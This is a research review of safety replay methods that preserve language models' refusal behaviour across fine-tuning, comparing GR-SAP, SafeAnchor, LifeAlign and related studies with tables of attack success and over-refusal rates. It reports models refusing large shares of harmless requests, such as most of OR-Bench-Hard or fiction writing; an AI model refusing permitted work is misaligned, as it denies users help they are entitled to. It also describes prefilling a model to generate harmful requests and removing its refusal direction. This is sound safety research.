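1. Generate requests. The trainer tells the model that it has refused a request about some topic, such as theft, and asks it to repeat the request. The trainer also writes the start of the model's reply, up to an opening quotation mark, so the likeliest continuation is a request of the kind the model refuses. With 38 harm topics and 512 attempts at each, this gives 19,456 requests.
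2. Filter them. A small language model measures how predictable each request is, and the trainer drops the most and least predictable 5%. If the embeddings of two requests have a cosine similarity above 0.85, only one stays. Requests that are too far from their topic's keyword also go.
3. Generate answers. The model answers each remaining request as if a user had sent it.
4. Revise the unsafe answers. The classifier WildGuard flags them, and the model gets each of those requests again with a note that it is harmful and an instruction to refuse. The new answer replaces the old one.
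5. Sample the buffer. Requests that the model first answered unsafely count as hard and the rest as easy. The trainer takes equal numbers of each, as long as there are enough hard ones.

Because unsafe answers usually make up less than 10% of the generated data, the last step makes a hard request more than nine times as likely to enter the buffer as an easy one.

The safety examples make up 10% of the training data, or about 717 out of 7,168 for school maths. The whole pool takes about 13 minutes to generate and process on one H100 GPU, and a trainer can reuse it for other tasks.

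### Results for four models

Fang and colleagues fine-tuned each model on five tasks: two maths datasets, medical questions, sentence completion and working out what a pronoun refers to. They then measured the "harmful score", another name for ASR, which is the share of answers to four sets of test requests that WildGuard flagged as unsafe. The table shows averages across the five tasks, with three runs of each.

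| Model | Before fine-tuning | No safety data | AEGIS | BeaverTails | GR-SAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2 | 0.60% | 0.95% | 2.53% | 14.01% | 0.50% |
| Llama 3 | 3.73% | 6.28% | 3.62% | 31.60% | 0.58% |
| Qwen2.5 | 12.39% | 16.41% | 11.78% | 42.21% | 10.70% |
| Mistral | 37.25% | 45.54% | 12.81% | 43.42% | 13.68% |

Fine-tuning with BeaverTails data made Llama 3 five times as harmful as fine-tuning without safety data, even though every example labelled unsafe had been removed. Zhang and colleagues saw similar damage from randomly chosen BeaverTails examples. An answer labelled "safe" can still comply with a harmful request, which may explain why Pham and colleagues got better results after rewriting BeaverTails answers as refusals.

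The cleaner AEGIS collection did about as well as GR-SAP on Qwen2.5 and Mistral. The 1.1-point gap on Qwen2.5 is small compared with the variation between AEGIS runs of the same task, which was typically about 3 points. GR-SAP's clearest advantages were on Llama 3 and on OLMo2, where AEGIS made the model slightly worse.

For OLMo2, GR-SAP could also be compared with the original safety data. The harmful score was 0.50% with GR-SAP and 0.60% with the original data. GR-SAP did just as well, but this was an easy test because fine-tuning without any safety data had raised OLMo2's score by only 0.35 points, so there was little damage to prevent.

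A better argument for using the generated data in place of the original is that the two are similar. On MAUVE, which measures similarity between collections of text and has a maximum of 1, GR-SAP's requests scored 0.455 against the originals, while three public datasets averaged 0.293. For requests and answers together, the scores were 0.646 and 0.244. The generated requests still differ noticeably from the originals.

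Most models learned the new tasks about as well with GR-SAP as without it. The exception is Mistral, whose accuracy on the pronoun task fell from 82.4% to 73.1%. The standard deviation between runs was 8.5 points, so at least one run must have gone badly.

The experiment uses WildGuard both to select which answers to revise and to score the finished models. If WildGuard misses some kind of harmful answer, GR-SAP leaves that kind in the buffer and the test doesn't count it as harmful. The choice of judge can matter a lot. Before fine-tuning, WildGuard flagged 37.3% of Mistral's answers, while Llama Guard flagged only 23.6%.

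### Deduplication and revision

The team rebuilt the buffer one step at a time for two of the models. Each filter in the table is added to those above it, but the last two rows show alternative ways to treat unsafe answers.

| Safety data | Llama 3 | OLMo2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.28% | 0.95% |
| Everything generated | 5.91% | 0.55% |
| With the predictability filter | 5.72% | 0.54% |
| With deduplication | 6.24% | 0.55% |
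| With the topic filter | 5.99% | 0.57% |
| Unsafe answers left out | 4.99% | 0.55% |
| Unsafe answers revised | 0.58% | 0.50% |

Replaying Llama 3's own unedited answers had almost no effect. The pool had the same kind of balance as Pham and colleagues' buffers, because the method makes the same number of attempts at each of the 38 topics. Balance evidently isn't enough when some of the answers are bad and most of the rest are refusals that the model already gives reliably.

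Deduplication didn't help Llama 3 either. The average harmful score rose from 5.72% to 6.24%, going up on four tasks and down on the fifth, but this could be chance. Repeated runs on the same task had a standard deviation of about 0.8 points, and each average covers fifteen runs, so the rise is about 1.7 standard errors if the runs are independent.

Diversity may still be useful despite this result. Deduplication removes near-copies but doesn't seek out unusual requests, and the pool already covered 38 topics. Fang and colleagues also tested deduplication only on a buffer that still contained unsafe answers. Removing near-copies from such a buffer can raise the share of unsafe answers if the requests the model writes repeatedly are the ones it refuses most reliably. Nobody has tested deduplication on the revised buffer, where it might have a different effect.

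Revision cut Llama 3's score from 5.99% to 0.58%, a drop far too large to be due to chance. It replaced the unsafe answers with refusals, and the equal sampling then increased the share of hard requests from under 10% to as much as half. The ablation doesn't separate the effects of these two changes.

In the row above, the team left out the unsafe answers, so the buffer contained only answers that WildGuard classified as safe, yet the score was still 4.99%. Most of the benefit must therefore come from including the hard requests with refusals, and not just from removing unsafe answers. It is still unknown how many hard requests the buffer needs. Revising the answers and then sampling at random would put up to 70 hard examples in the maths buffer instead of about 360. Alssum and colleagues protected a different model with 50 refusals, so 70 might be enough.

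Choosing hard requests is itself a selection rule, and it works well here. It is closer to the preference for high-loss safety examples in *Two to Tango* than to diversity-aware selection. The hard requests may also add variety, since they are by definition unlike the ones the model has learned to refuse. But the method finds them by testing the model, which reveals gaps in its refusals more directly than measuring distances between embeddings.

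OLMo2 gained almost nothing from any of this. Its unedited answers already brought the score down to 0.55%, presumably because so few of them were unsafe.

### The same pattern in reasoning models

*ThinkSafe* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) independently got a similar result. It trained reasoning models on answers the models had written themselves to requests from a public dataset. For harmful requests, it told the model that the request was harmful and that it should refuse, and removed this instruction before training. A classifier, Llama Guard, screened the answers.

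For comparison, the model also generated answers without the instruction to refuse. It generated five for each request, and the request was kept only if all five were safe. On Qwen3-8B, the average of three harmful-answer rates and the over-refusal rate was 19.6% before training, 21.3% after training on these answers, and 4.5% after training on answers generated with the instruction.

The five-answer rule shows how filtering can discard the most useful requests. If the model gives a safe answer with probability $\alpha$, the request survives with probability $\alpha^5$. A request that the model handles safely 95% of the time has a 77% chance of surviving, compared with 3% for one that it handles safely half the time. The filter therefore keeps mostly requests on which the model needs no further training.

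This was a separate round of safety training rather than replay during a new task, so it tests how to improve refusals, not how to preserve them.

### The cost in over-refusal

One of the requests Llama 3 generated was for a vivid description of a murder scene for a crime novel, and Llama 3 agreed to write it. Fang and colleagues give this as an example of an unsafe answer, which the method would replace with a refusal. Many people would consider the request reasonable, and a buffer in which half the examples are borderline cases like this could teach a model to refuse a lot of fiction. The team didn't measure over-refusal.

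*Safety for Whom?* (López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a related experiment on Qwen3-8B. The goal was for the model to refuse requests for political manipulation but still answer ordinary questions about politics. After training only on refusals it had generated itself, the model gave unsafe answers to 0.1% of the requests in three general safety tests, down from 26.3%. But it also refused 74% of the harmless questions in XSTest, up from 2%.

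Harmless requests with helpful answers repaired much of the damage, especially when the model had written the answers. In a matched pair of runs, the over-refusal rate was 15.2% with answers from an outside dataset and 5.2% with the model's own. The team had checked only the model's own answers for refusals, so authorship may not explain the whole difference. Unsafe answers became slightly more common.

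Adding harmless requests closely matched to the harmful ones also worked well. It lowered wrongful refusals of such harmless requests from 32.9% to 4.2%, while refusals of the harmful ones fell only from 91.9% to 87.7%.

Lee and colleagues included harmless requests from the start, and Qwen3-8B's over-refusal rate rose only from 0.4% to 1.2%. Generated refusals therefore don't have to make a model overcautious, but trainers using GR-SAP should probably add harmless requests and test for over-refusal.

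The model can also fail to generate safe answers to hard requests. López-Ávila and colleagues found that a single instruction to refuse failed to produce an acceptable refusal for 19.9% of their requests. Retrying with progressively stronger instructions reduced this to 0.2%. GR-SAP revises each unsafe answer only once, and its paper describes no check of the revised answers, so some may still comply with the harmful request.

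### Too much of the model's own data

Fang and colleagues varied the safety share of the training data from zero to 30% and found that 10% was enough. With 30%, the harmful score rose again in most cases. After training on school maths, Llama 3 gave unsafe answers to 0.86% of WildJailbreak's requests with a safety share of 10% and to 8.07% with 30%. With the harder maths dataset, the unsafe answers rose from 0.62% to 4.54%.

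This is odd, because their own theory points the other way. It bounds the loss of safety by a sum of terms, one of which is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{\lambda}=\frac{1-r}{r}$$

where $r$ is the safety share. Going from 10% to 30% cuts this term from 9 to 2.3. The other terms measure how far the generated data is from the original safety data, and they don't grow with $r$. An upper bound can't rule out a rebound, but this one gives no reason to expect it.

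The team suggests that a large amount of generated data adds noise that blurs the model's safety boundaries. A shortage of hard requests is another possible cause, but it doesn't explain the rise very well on its own. A 30% share of the maths data is about 2,150 examples, so half would be about 1,075 hard requests. Even if Llama 3 had produced only 600 and easy requests had made up the other 72%, the buffer would still have contained more hard examples than the smaller one did. Reporting the number of hard examples at each share would help test this explanation.

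### Why the model's own answers may protect earlier behaviour

Suppose that a trainer samples an answer $y$ from the model's own probabilities $P_\theta(y\mid x)$ and then trains on it. Averaged over all the answers the model might give, the first training step has no effect:

$$\sum_y P_\theta(y\mid x)\,\nabla_\theta\log P_\theta(y\mid x)=\sum_y\nabla_\theta P_\theta(y\mid x)=\nabla_\theta 1=0$$

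If a model refuses a request nine times out of ten, about 90% of a large sample of its answers will be refusals, and training on that sample leaves the refusal rate where it is. If maths training later lowers the rate to 60%, training on the same sample raises it back towards 90%.

The model's own unedited answers work much like the stored logits in dark experience replay. Refusals written by another model or a person train the model, from the first step, partly to refuse more often and partly to word its refusals differently.

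This helps explain the ablation. A buffer of Llama 3's unedited answers could be expected, at best, to keep the model's harmful score near the original 3.73%. The revised answers were written just after the model had been told to refuse, so training on them pushes it to refuse more than it originally did, and its harmful score fell well below 3.73%.

The result is exact only when the answers follow the model's own probabilities. *Forgetting in Language Models* generates its replay text that way, at a sampling temperature of 1. GR-SAP generates answers at 0.8, which favours more likely tokens. Two tokens with probabilities of 90% and 10% are instead sampled roughly 94% and 6% of the time, so replay slightly strengthens whatever the model usually does.

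For training on new tasks, *Retaining by Doing* compares fine-tuning on answers from a larger model with reinforcement learning, where the model trains on answers it has just written (on-policy data). The table shows how much Llama 3.1 8B's average accuracy fell on tasks other than the one it was learning. A negative number is a gain.

| New task | Fine-tuning on another model's answers | Reinforcement learning |
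|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 27.8 points | 3.4 |
| General knowledge | 38.5 | −0.2 |
| Arithmetic puzzles | 36.4 | −0.5 |

The other tasks included two safety tests, WildJailbreak and WildGuardTest. Their results appear only in the average, so the experiment supports a general claim about forgetting but doesn't show how well the model retained its refusal behavior.

The proposed explanation is that fine-tuning on outside answers causes more forgetting because it raises the probability of text the model would seldom write, possibly by taking probability from things the model already does well. Reinforcement learning mostly shifts probability among answers the model already gives. Forgetting stayed low in most tests without the penalty that reinforcement learning commonly uses to keep a model close to its starting point, so that penalty wasn't the main cause of the low forgetting.

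Training a model on its own answers did not prevent forgetting when it wrote them all before training. In one test, Llama 3.2 1B learned general knowledge from correct answers it had written in advance, and its accuracy on other tasks fell by 34.6 points, compared with 28.9 points when it learned from another model's answers. Generating new answers at the start of each pass through the data greatly reduced forgetting in the models tested this way.

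A safety buffer is also written in advance, but its age matters less than that of new-task answers, which are meant to change the model. The buffer is meant to preserve the starting model's behaviour, so the starting model is the right source for it. Lee and colleagues found little benefit from fresher safety answers. On Qwen3-0.6B, using newly written answers throughout training lowered their combined safety measure to 28.9%, compared with 29.7% for answers written once, and took about twelve times as long.

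The writing style of the safety answers seems to matter. When Lee and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on safety answers from a DeepSeek model of similar size, its average score on reasoning tasks fell by 22.6 points, compared with half a point when they trained it on its own answers. The perplexity gap measures a related property, since it favours answers to which the starting model already assigns high probability.

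### Replay in a released model

Jupiter-N is a model with 120 billion weights that the British company Locai Labs made by fine-tuning Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super. The company wanted it to speak Welsh, know British customs and work better in a computer terminal. According to the *Jupiter-N Technical Report*, about 25,000 of the 116,000 training examples were there to prevent forgetting:

- 15,000 came from Nemotron's original training data for chat and following instructions.
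- 8,200 were Nemotron's answers to prompts from UltraChat, a public collection of conversations.
- 2,060 were examples of Nemotron's written reasoning.

The report describes 22% of the mixture as on-policy. The three groups above add up to 22%, so this figure seems to include the original chat data, whether or not Nemotron generated it.

None of the groups is a safety buffer. The only safety test was AgentHarm, a set of 110 malicious tasks for AI agents. The harmful completion rate fell from 78.6% to 73.4% with written reasoning turned off, and from 55.4% to 53.8% with it on. These drops amount to about six tasks and two tasks, so safety, which was poor to begin with, probably stayed about the same.

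It is hard to know whether replay preserved Jupiter-N's safety training, because Locai Labs trained the model gently, with LoRA and a single pass through the data, and reports no safety score for a version without replay. Its trials on a smaller Nemotron model compared training with and without replay, but only on other abilities. The instruction-following score was 86.1% without replay and 88.2% with generated replay, close to the original 88.7%. Maths stayed about four points below its original level with or without replay. The team also changed the training settings between trials, so the gain in instruction following may not be due to replay alone.

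## Replay across several updates in a row

A model in use may go through dozens of updates, but most experiments on safety replay stop after one. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado fine-tuned models three times in a row, on completing Python code, summarising German texts and answering science questions. They tried all six orders, because the damage from one update may depend on the updates before it.

The two main models were Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Each model trained with LoRA for three passes over a task's 5,000 examples before moving on to the next task. Runs with replay added the same 500 safety examples to every task, so by the end the model had trained on each stored example nine times.

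### How task order changes the damage

Without replay, both models became less safe in every order. Mistral's ASR rose from 52.1% to an average of 68.7%, and Llama's from 5.8% to an average of 33.5%.

| Order of tasks | Mistral, after all three | Llama, after one | Llama, after two | Llama, after all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code, summaries, science | 76.2% | 30.4% | 30.4% | 43.3% |
| Summaries, code, science | 74.6% | 28.7% | 30.4% | 52.1% |
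| Code, science, summaries | 73.8% | 30.4% | 34.6% | 33.8% |
| Science, code, summaries | 62.5% | 10.4% | 22.1% | 27.9% |
| Summaries, science, code | 67.1% | 28.7% | 38.8% | 24.6% |
| Science, summaries, code | 57.9% | 10.4% | 22.1% | 19.6% |

Much of the difference comes from which task is last. Llama's final ASR averaged 47.7% when science came last and 22.1% when code did. Mistral's averaged 75.4% and 62.5%. A repeat on Mistral with a different random seed gave the same ranking but a smaller gap, 74.8% against 66.9%.

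Data that seems nearly harmless when tested on a fresh model can do more damage after other updates, as the science questions show. When Llama was fine-tuned on them first, its ASR rose by less than 5 points, the smallest increase among the three tasks. When they came last, it rose by 13 points with the earlier tasks in one order and 22 with them in the other. Perhaps the earlier updates had already weakened the model's refusals.

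Fine-tuning on code had the opposite effect. When code came last, the ASR fell during that update on both models and in both orders, though never back to its original level. The drop doesn't necessarily mean that the models began refusing again, since the ASR also falls when a model gives a useless response to a harmful request.

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado also split the code data into three updates of about 1,667 examples each. The ASR rose by 17.5 points on Mistral and 22.9 on Llama, compared with 7.1 and 24.6 points after a single update on 5,000 code examples. Splitting the training more than doubled the increase on Mistral but made little difference on Llama. These are single runs, so the difference between the models may be due to chance.

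Some models are much less fragile. Gemma-2-9B-IT, which Ruellan and Benavides-Prado tested as a check, went from 2.1% to an average of only 8.5% across the six orders.

### Stored answers and stored logits

The replay runs all used the same buffer and differed only in the loss. One version trained on the written answers in the buffer (plain replay), another matched the original model's logits (DER), and a third did both (DER++). The table gives Mistral's results after all three tasks, averaged over three of the orders. OR-Bench-Hard is a set of harmless requests that closely resemble harmful ones, and most models do worse on it than on XSTest.

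| Mistral | ASR | Over-refusal, XSTest | Over-refusal, OR-Bench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 52.1% | 4.8% | 13.0% |
| No replay | 69.6% | 2.8% | 3.9% |
| Stored answers | 1.0% | 28.0% | 66.4% |
| Stored logits | 46.7% | 7.9% | 18.1% |
| Both | 7.1% | 17.3% | 60.5% |

Replay with stored answers almost eliminated harmful answers, but the model refused two thirds of the harmless requests in OR-Bench-Hard. Replay with stored logits prevented the damage from fine-tuning but otherwise changed Mistral little, so it still answered nearly half of the harmful requests.

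This trade-off does not show up in the task scores. The final code score was between 53.2 and 54.1 in every version, with or without replay. A developer who checked only the ASR and the task scores would choose stored answers and learn about the refusals only when users reported them.

Llama started with an ASR of only 5.8% but already refused 72.4% of OR-Bench-Hard. With stored logits, these figures changed little, to 4.9% and 74.9%. Over-refusal on XSTest also changed little, from 4.8% to 4.5%. Stored answers lowered the ASR by 4.6 points, to 1.2%, but raised over-refusal on XSTest by about 20 points, to 24.9%, which is a poor trade-off for most purposes.

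Alssum and colleagues left open whether DER makes a model overcautious or only preserves the caution it already had. These results favour the second explanation, because using stored logits raised over-refusal by at most about 5 points on either test. The buffers differed, though, because Alssum and colleagues apparently stored no harmless requests in theirs.

Replay also removed most of the effect of task order. With both losses, the final ASR over the six orders ranged from 6.2% to 8.8% on Mistral and from 0.8% to 2.1% on Llama.

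### Why matching logits preserves the original model's faults

Replaying written refusals keeps training the model to refuse more often, while replaying stored logits trains it to match its original behaviour exactly, including its faults. If the original model refused a harmful request 80% of the time, matching its logits penalises a model that has dropped to 60%, but it also penalises one that has improved to 99%.

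The same applies to requests outside the buffer. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado stored only harmful requests that the original model had refused and harmless ones that it had answered, so Mistral's logits on the stored requests were mostly good. Its faults were on other requests, and a loss that holds the model near its starting point does not correct them.

This filter excludes the hard requests that made such a difference for Fang and colleagues, yet plain replay still lowered Mistral's ASR to 1.0%. This may be because these refusals came from WildJailbreak, whereas Fang and colleagues' easy requests were paired with the model's own answers, and training on those changes the model very little.

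Combining the two losses has less effect than the sum of their separate effects. Adding stored answers lowered Mistral's ASR by 68.6 points without stored logits, but by only 39.6 points with them. The logits had already prevented some of the damage, and once the model refuses more than it originally did, the two losses push it in opposite directions.

The right loss depends on whether the original model's safety behavior is worth preserving. Matching the original model's logits suits a model like Llama, whose attack success rate was low to begin with. Training on written refusals suits a model like Mistral, but this is new safety training and needs the same checks for overcaution as any other.

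Ruellan and Benavides-Prado also measured how far training rotated each model's "refusal direction", the difference between its average internal activity on harmful and harmless requests. On Mistral, training with stored logits barely moved the direction (its cosine similarity with the original was 0.976). Training with stored answers and fine-tuning without replay rotated it much further (0.718 and 0.737), although stored answers produced the safest version of the model and fine-tuning without replay the least safe. On Llama, removing the direction eliminated 71% of refusals after training with stored logits but only 6% after training with stored answers. A developer therefore can't confirm that a model is still safe by checking that this direction is intact.

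### The ratio of harmful to harmless requests

The main buffer held 350 harmful requests and 150 harmless ones. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado also tried 250 of each, which is class-balanced selection with two classes. They tested the balanced buffer only on Mistral, with both losses, in two of the six orders.

| Order and buffer | ASR | Over-refusal, XSTest | Over-refusal, OR-Bench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
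| Science, summaries, code: 70:30 | 8.3% | 17.6% | 58.8% |
| Science, summaries, code: 50:50 | 13.8% | 16.0% | 48.0% |
| Summaries, code, science: 70:30 | 6.7% | 17.6% | 64.6% |
| Summaries, code, science: 50:50 | 7.9% | 16.8% | 50.0% |

In the two orders, balance lowered over-refusal on OR-Bench-Hard by 11 and 15 points and raised the ASR by 6 points and 1 point. The 1-point rise is three more harmful answers out of 240, which could easily be chance. Balance hardly helped on XSTest, where it changed the outcome for four questions in one order and two in the other.

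Even so, swapping 100 examples affected over-refusal more than balancing by harm category affected anything Pham and colleagues measured. It makes sense that the split between refusals and helpful answers would matter more, because those teach the model opposite things, while refusals about different crimes teach it much the same thing.

With a balanced buffer, the model still refused about half of OR-Bench-Hard, compared with 13.0% before fine-tuning. One reason may be that the two classes in the buffer also differ in style. The harmful requests are plainly worded, while the harmless ones are elaborately framed to look like attacks. A model could partly fit such a buffer by refusing plain requests on dangerous subjects and answering elaborate ones. It would then refuse plainly worded harmless questions on those subjects, and it might also become more willing to answer disguised harmful ones,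 though the study didn't test this. Replacing some examples with plain harmless requests and disguised harmful ones would remove the style cue without enlarging the buffer.

Choosing better refusals can lower the attack success rate only slightly, because it is already between 1% and 7%. Over-refusal is 60%, which leaves far more room for improvement, so a selection rule for this kind of buffer should probably focus on the harmless examples.

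### Replaying only when a test fails

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *SafeAnchor*, use replay as a repair when a model does worse on a safety test, rather than during every update. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on medical, legal and coding data in turn, and later extended the series to finance and science. Their safety score, out of 100, averages measures of how often the model refuses harmful requests, how truthful it is, and how free it is of social bias.

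| Method | Before | Medical | Legal | Code | Finance | Science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain LoRA | 91.4 | 78.3 | 61.5 | 43.6 | 32.7 | 24.9 |
| 10% random safety data in each task | 91.4 | 82.5 | 73.8 | 64.8 | 57.2 | 50.9 |
| SafeAnchor | 91.4 | 89.8 | 87.1 | 85.2 | 83.4 | 81.6 |

Restricting the updates provides most of the protection. The method uses 500 safety examples to find the directions in the LoRA weights that matter most for safety, then removes most of the component of each task update that lies along those directions. It also penalises changes in the model's outputs on the same 500 requests.

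After each update, the model answers 200 harmful requests from HarmBench, and a classifier counts the refusals. If the refusal rate is below 95% of its original value, the model trains for 200 steps on a mixture of the safety examples and the current task's data. If it fails the test again, it gets at most one more round. (The paper works out the threshold from 91.4, which is the combined safety score and not a refusal rate, so it isn't entirely clear what the trigger measures.)

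In five runs of three updates each, replay started 3 of a possible 15 times, once after the legal data and twice after the code. It raised the average test score from 86.2 to 88.9. Doubling the repair to 400 steps added only another 0.2 points and made the model slightly worse at its tasks.

Guo and colleagues added the parts of the method one at a time. Restricting the updates raised the final safety score from 43.6 to 82.4, and penalizing changed outputs raised it to 83.7. Testing with replay, added last, raised it another 1.5 points to 85.2.

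Stored examples contribute more than that figure suggests. Every part of the method uses the same 500 examples, and the penalty on changed outputs is a kind of replay, much like matching stored logits. Replay also came last, when little damage was left to repair, and no run tested it without the other parts. The method worked nearly as well with fewer examples, scoring 83.1 with 100 and 85.4 with 1,000.

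The random safety data in the table isn't a very good test of ordinary replay either, because it came from BeaverTails, and random BeaverTails examples made models less safe in other experiments. Random examples from a cleaner pool might have done much better than 64.8.

The safety score calls for some caution. The fall from 91.4 to 43.6 totals 143 points across the three components. Refusals can account for at most 100 of those, so truthfulness and bias must have become much worse too. Guo and colleagues don't report over-refusal, so some of the high score could come from refusing harmless requests.

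Their results also show almost no effect of task order. With plain LoRA, the final score was between 40.5 and 44.9 in all six orders of the first three tasks, a far narrower range than Ruellan and Benavides-Prado found. The score averages refusals with two other measures, which may hide some of the variation, and the two studies used different tasks.

Replaying safety examples only when the refusal rate falls below a threshold should limit overtraining on refusals, but an average rate can hide a complete failure on one kind of harm. Suppose the original model refuses all 200 test requests, 10 of which are about weapons. After an update, the model could answer all 10 and still refuse 95% of the requests, which isn't low enough to trigger replay. A separate threshold for each harm category would catch this, but with so few requests per category it would also give more false alarms.

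### Keeping a buffer up to date

A buffer that works for three updates may not work for fifty. With three passes per update, the model would train on a fixed set of 500 examples 150 times over fifty updates. It could nearly memorize those answers while its refusals of other requests weakened. Drawing a new sample from the pool for each update would reduce the repetition but require keeping the whole pool.

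New kinds of misuse also appear. If a developer adds 50 refusals about a new type of fraud to a pool of 10,000, a random buffer of 500 will include two or three of them on average, whereas class-balanced selection can reserve places for the new category. Matching the original model's logits wouldn't help, because a model that has never learned to refuse these requests may have logits that favour the harmful answer, so the developer has to train on written refusals instead.

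The wording of refusals affects how long they last. In a test without replay in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, a Llama-3-8B model that had learned fixed refusal phrases refused 60.6% of harmful requests before fine-tuning on maths and 16.2% afterwards. For a model that had learned to explain what was wrong with each request, the refusal rate fell from 67.7% to 34.2%. A developer can restore refusals by replaying them at every update, but a customer who fine-tunes the released model may not replay them, so the more durable refusals are probably worth the effort.

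#### When the policy changes

A stored refusal can also become wrong when the policy changes. The safety judge in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* works from a list of 11 prohibited uses that includes political campaigning and tailored financial advice. If a developer later allows financial advice, every stored refusal on the subject trains the model to break the new policy. These refusals are much easier to find if each example has a category label and a date, even when the buffer's examples are chosen at random.

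In *LifeAlign*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) study how a model can learn new preferences without losing old ones. They trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct on six datasets in turn, covering qualities such as helpfulness, harmlessness and truthfulness. Each example pairs a preferred response with a worse one. After training on each dataset, they add a random 20% of its examples to a fixed-size replay buffer, removing the oldest examples when the buffer is full.

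The loss gives less weight to pairs that the model already ranks correctly:

$$L=-\big(1-\sigma(r)\big)^2\log\sigma(r)$$

Here $r$ measures how much more the model favours the preferred response than a reference model does, and $\sigma$ turns it into a number between 0 and 1. When $\sigma(r)$ is 0.9, the factor in front is 0.01 and the pair has almost no influence. The factor rises to 0.25 when $\sigma(r)$ is 0.5 and to 0.81 when it is 0.1, so replay concentrates on whatever the model has forgotten. A further step trims each finished LoRA update to its main directions and halves the part that overlaps with earlier updates.

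A judge model gave the full method a final average score of 57.4, compared with 49.1 for plain replay. The new loss, which changes how the examples are weighted, scored 51.8 on its own. Trimming, which changes how the updates combine, scored 55.6 on its own, so it accounts for most of the gain.

Li and colleagues present this as a way to follow changing values, but their datasets mostly add new preferences to the old ones. None deliberately reverses an earlier policy, and their measure of forgetting would count a correct change of policy as forgetting. Their training loss could also make such a reversal harder. For example, once the model had learned to give financial advice, an old pair that prefers a refusal would have a low $\sigma(r)$, so the loss would give that pair a large weight and push the model back towards refusing. Any rule that favours stored examples with a high loss has this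 weakness, since a high loss may mean that the model has forgotten something or that the developer has changed the policy on purpose.

Discarding the oldest examples eventually removes those that reflect an old policy, but it also removes everything else of the same age, including still-valid examples such as refusals about nerve agents.

#### Which model's logits to match

Stored logits can also go out of date. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado matched the original model's logits through all three updates, while SafeAnchor's penalty compares the model with the version from just before the current update. The original model is a fixed standard, so matching it keeps small losses from accumulating, but also works against any later improvement on the stored requests. A recent version includes those improvements, along with any damage from earlier updates. If each update lost 2% of the remaining refusals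 and the resulting model became the next standard, 18% would be gone after ten updates.

When a developer moves to a base model with a different vocabulary, the old logits become useless, because they contain one number for each token and the two models' tokens don't match. The text of the requests and answers is easy to reuse with the new model, so it makes sense to store the text permanently and recompute the logits when needed.

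#### Test examples in the buffer

If a developer adds test requests that a model failed to the replay buffer, the score on those requests improves whether or not the model has become safer in general. After many updates, the test may measure little except memorization. Public collections of requests can also overlap, so replay examples drawn at random from one may include near-copies of test requests from another.

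SafeAnchor has a milder version of this problem. Its 200 trigger requests and the 200 requests in its final refusal test both come from HarmBench. The paper states that the trigger set is separate from the safety examples used in training, but not whether it is separate from the final test. Even if the two sets share no requests, the requests used to determine when to repair the model are of the same kind as those in the final test. It would be safer to use one collection for triggering replay and another for judging the result, and to remove near-copies of both from the pool before selection.

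### Selection rules over several updates

No published study appears to have compared rules for choosing a safety buffer over several updates in a row. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado used one buffer size and one source, and varied only the ratio. SafeAnchor varied the number of examples but not the method of choosing them, and LifeAlign used random samples throughout.

Bach and colleagues come closest to testing this, with four tasks in a row, but they chose among the new task's examples and replayed nothing. Their filter kept its advantage on a test they hadn't used to develop it. On Llama-3.1-8B, the attack success rate on HarmBench was 27.8% with all the new data, 17.2% with a random fifth of it and 5.0% with the examples of moderate gradient size that the filter selected. Training on less new data lowered the attack success rate even when the examples were chosen at random, so a fair test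 of a replay buffer has to hold the amount of new data constant.

*The Long-Term Effects of Data Selection in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) sets out a suitable design for ordinary tasks. It lists rules for selecting data at random or by loss, gradients, diversity or quality, and retests the model on all earlier stages after each new one. It also measures how quickly the model learns the next task, which would show whether a replay buffer protects old behaviour by making the model harder to change.

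Testing after a later update matters because two sets of safety data can look equally good at first. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* trained one copy of Mistral-7B-Instruct on preference pairs from a public dataset and another on pairs chosen from the model's own responses for being both safe and helpful. Immediately afterwards, the models gave harmful answers to 0.06% and 0.19% of harmful requests, respectively. After further fine-tuning on Alpaca without replay, the figures rose to 75.4% and 71.3%.

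## How open-ended generation differs from classification

An image classifier picks one label from a fixed list, while a chatbot can respond to a harmful request in countless ways, some safe and some not. The people testing the chatbot may also be trying to make it fail. Researchers designed most rules for selecting replay examples with classifiers in mind, so they rely on assumptions that don't always hold for safety training.

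### Harm categories are a choice

In a collection of digits, every picture belongs to exactly one class, and the number of classes is undisputed. Harm categories come from a list that somebody wrote, so what counts as a balanced buffer depends on that list. If a buffer has room for 350 refusals and the list has 14 categories, one of them weapons, equal shares give weapons 25 places. Another valid list might split weapons into chemical, biological and conventional, for 16 categories in total, and weapons would then get about 66 places from the same pool.

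Categories also overlap, as they did for Pham and colleagues. If a trainer picks 25 examples each for fraud and privacy, and 10 of the fraud examples also involve privacy, the buffer contains 35 privacy examples.

New categories are also harder to handle. Class-balanced reservoir sampling handles new image classes well because the images come labelled, but new kinds of misuse don't. A labelling model will probably put them in the closest existing category, where they share a limited number of replay slots with many familiar requests.

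### One label, many acceptable answers

A picture of a seven has one correct label, but a question about picking locks has many acceptable answers, including a short refusal, a general explanation of how locks work and advice to call a locksmith. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) explains that OpenAI trained GPT-5 to choose between answering in full, giving general information without the dangerous details, and declining while suggesting an alternative.

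The team's reason was that judging the request alone gave erratic results. An earlier model, o3, fully answered a neutrally worded technical question about igniting a firework compound, then refused when the same question sounded more suspicious. For GPT-5, the reinforcement learning reward depends on the response:

$$r=h\cdot s$$

Here $h$ is helpfulness and $s$ is safety, both between 0 and 1. If a curt refusal scores 0.2 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, its reward is 0.2. A safe overview with a helpfulness of 0.7 gets 0.7, and dangerous instructions get zero however helpful they are. The team also compared two smaller models that differed only in their safety training. The model trained with the new method gave safer responses to requests that had both legitimate and harmful uses, and the two models were about equally safe when the request was openly malicious.

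*ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a wider shift in research from bare refusals towards explanations and safer alternatives. Replaying a buffer of plain refusals could work against this kind of training, because it would push the model from partial help to none. The buffer for such a model probably needs examples of refusals, explanations and safer alternatives.

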